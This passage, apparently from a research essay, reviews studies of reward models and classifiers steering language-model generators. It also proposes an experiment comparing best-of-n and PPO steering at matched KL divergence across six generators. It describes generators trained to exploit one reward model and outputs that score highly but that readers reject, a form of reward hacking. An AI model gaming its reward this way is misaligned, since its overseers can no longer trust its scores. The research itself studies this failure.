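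In the Mutual-Taught results, Mistral's win rate with the most refined reward model rose over the original by 8.2 points before adjusting for length and 4.8 points after. Its answers had probably become longer, since automatic judges tend to favour long answers. Llama's answers to the same benchmark became 12% longer between the first and second iterations. The reward model may have made both generators' answers longer, but Shi and colleagues did not test this.

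*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) trained generators to write answers that a particular reward model scored highly but other judges did not. Answers that fooled a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had only a weak effect on other reward models, and answers that fooled one of two Nemotron models did not fool the other. This suggests that checking one reward model with another can be useful. However, the experiment varied the reward model rather than the generator, so it doesn't show whether one classifier can steer different generators.

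No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have used one fixed classifier to steer generators from several families to the same KL divergence and then asked readers whether their outputs contained the same errors.

### A test that would settle the question

Such a test could use one frozen sentiment classifier that reads finished text and six open-weight generators, a small and a large one from each of three developers. Best-of-$n$ would simplify the comparison because its KL divergence depends only on $n$, as long as the scores do not tie. Using the same $n$ would therefore give every generator the same divergence. The comparison should match the total divergence for each text rather than the divergence per token, because different tokenisers divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

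Each generator would write 1,024 short continuations for each of 200 openings, for a total of about 1.2 million texts. The experimenters could then select the best of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 from the same pool, which covers divergences from 0 to 5.9 nats. Three readers would judge the sentiment, fluency and relevance of each selected text without knowing which generator had written it, which would require 21,600 readings. Held-out judges with different pretraining and training labels would score the same texts. Their scores would also show how far automatic judges could replace readers in later tests.

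The results for $n = 1$ are needed as a baseline because generators differ before any steering. If readers judged more of the texts positive as $n$ grew, the classifier would have worked on that generator. A safe steering strength would have transferred between generators if the readers' ratings peaked at about the same divergence for each one. With 200 texts per setting, a share near one half has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so the test could detect only large differences between the peaks.

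Best-of-$n$ might not steer a generator far enough for its text to get worse. The experimenters could therefore also train each generator with PPO, adjusting $\beta$ to hold the divergence at 5, 10 and 20 nats. Comparing the 5-nat runs with best-of-$n$ at a similar divergence would show whether problems like those Malik and colleagues found come from the amount of steering or from training itself.

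To test whether failures recur across generators, the experimenters would collect the texts that the classifier scored highly but readers rejected, and calculate each text's probability under all six base generators. They would then use the formula for $q^*$ to predict which generators should produce similar failures, and at what strength. Readers could check those predictions against the steered texts by looking for shared patterns, such as review-like praise and repeated sentences.

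Classifiers that score unfinished text would need a separate comparison. Researchers would steer generator B twice, once with a scorer trained on texts completed by generator A and once with a scorer trained on texts completed by B, using the same text classifier to label both sets. If A and B had the same vocabulary, any difference between the results would measure how much worse the steering is because A continues text differently from B. Repeating the comparison with a generator that had a different vocabulary would show how much the tokeniser adds to this difference.
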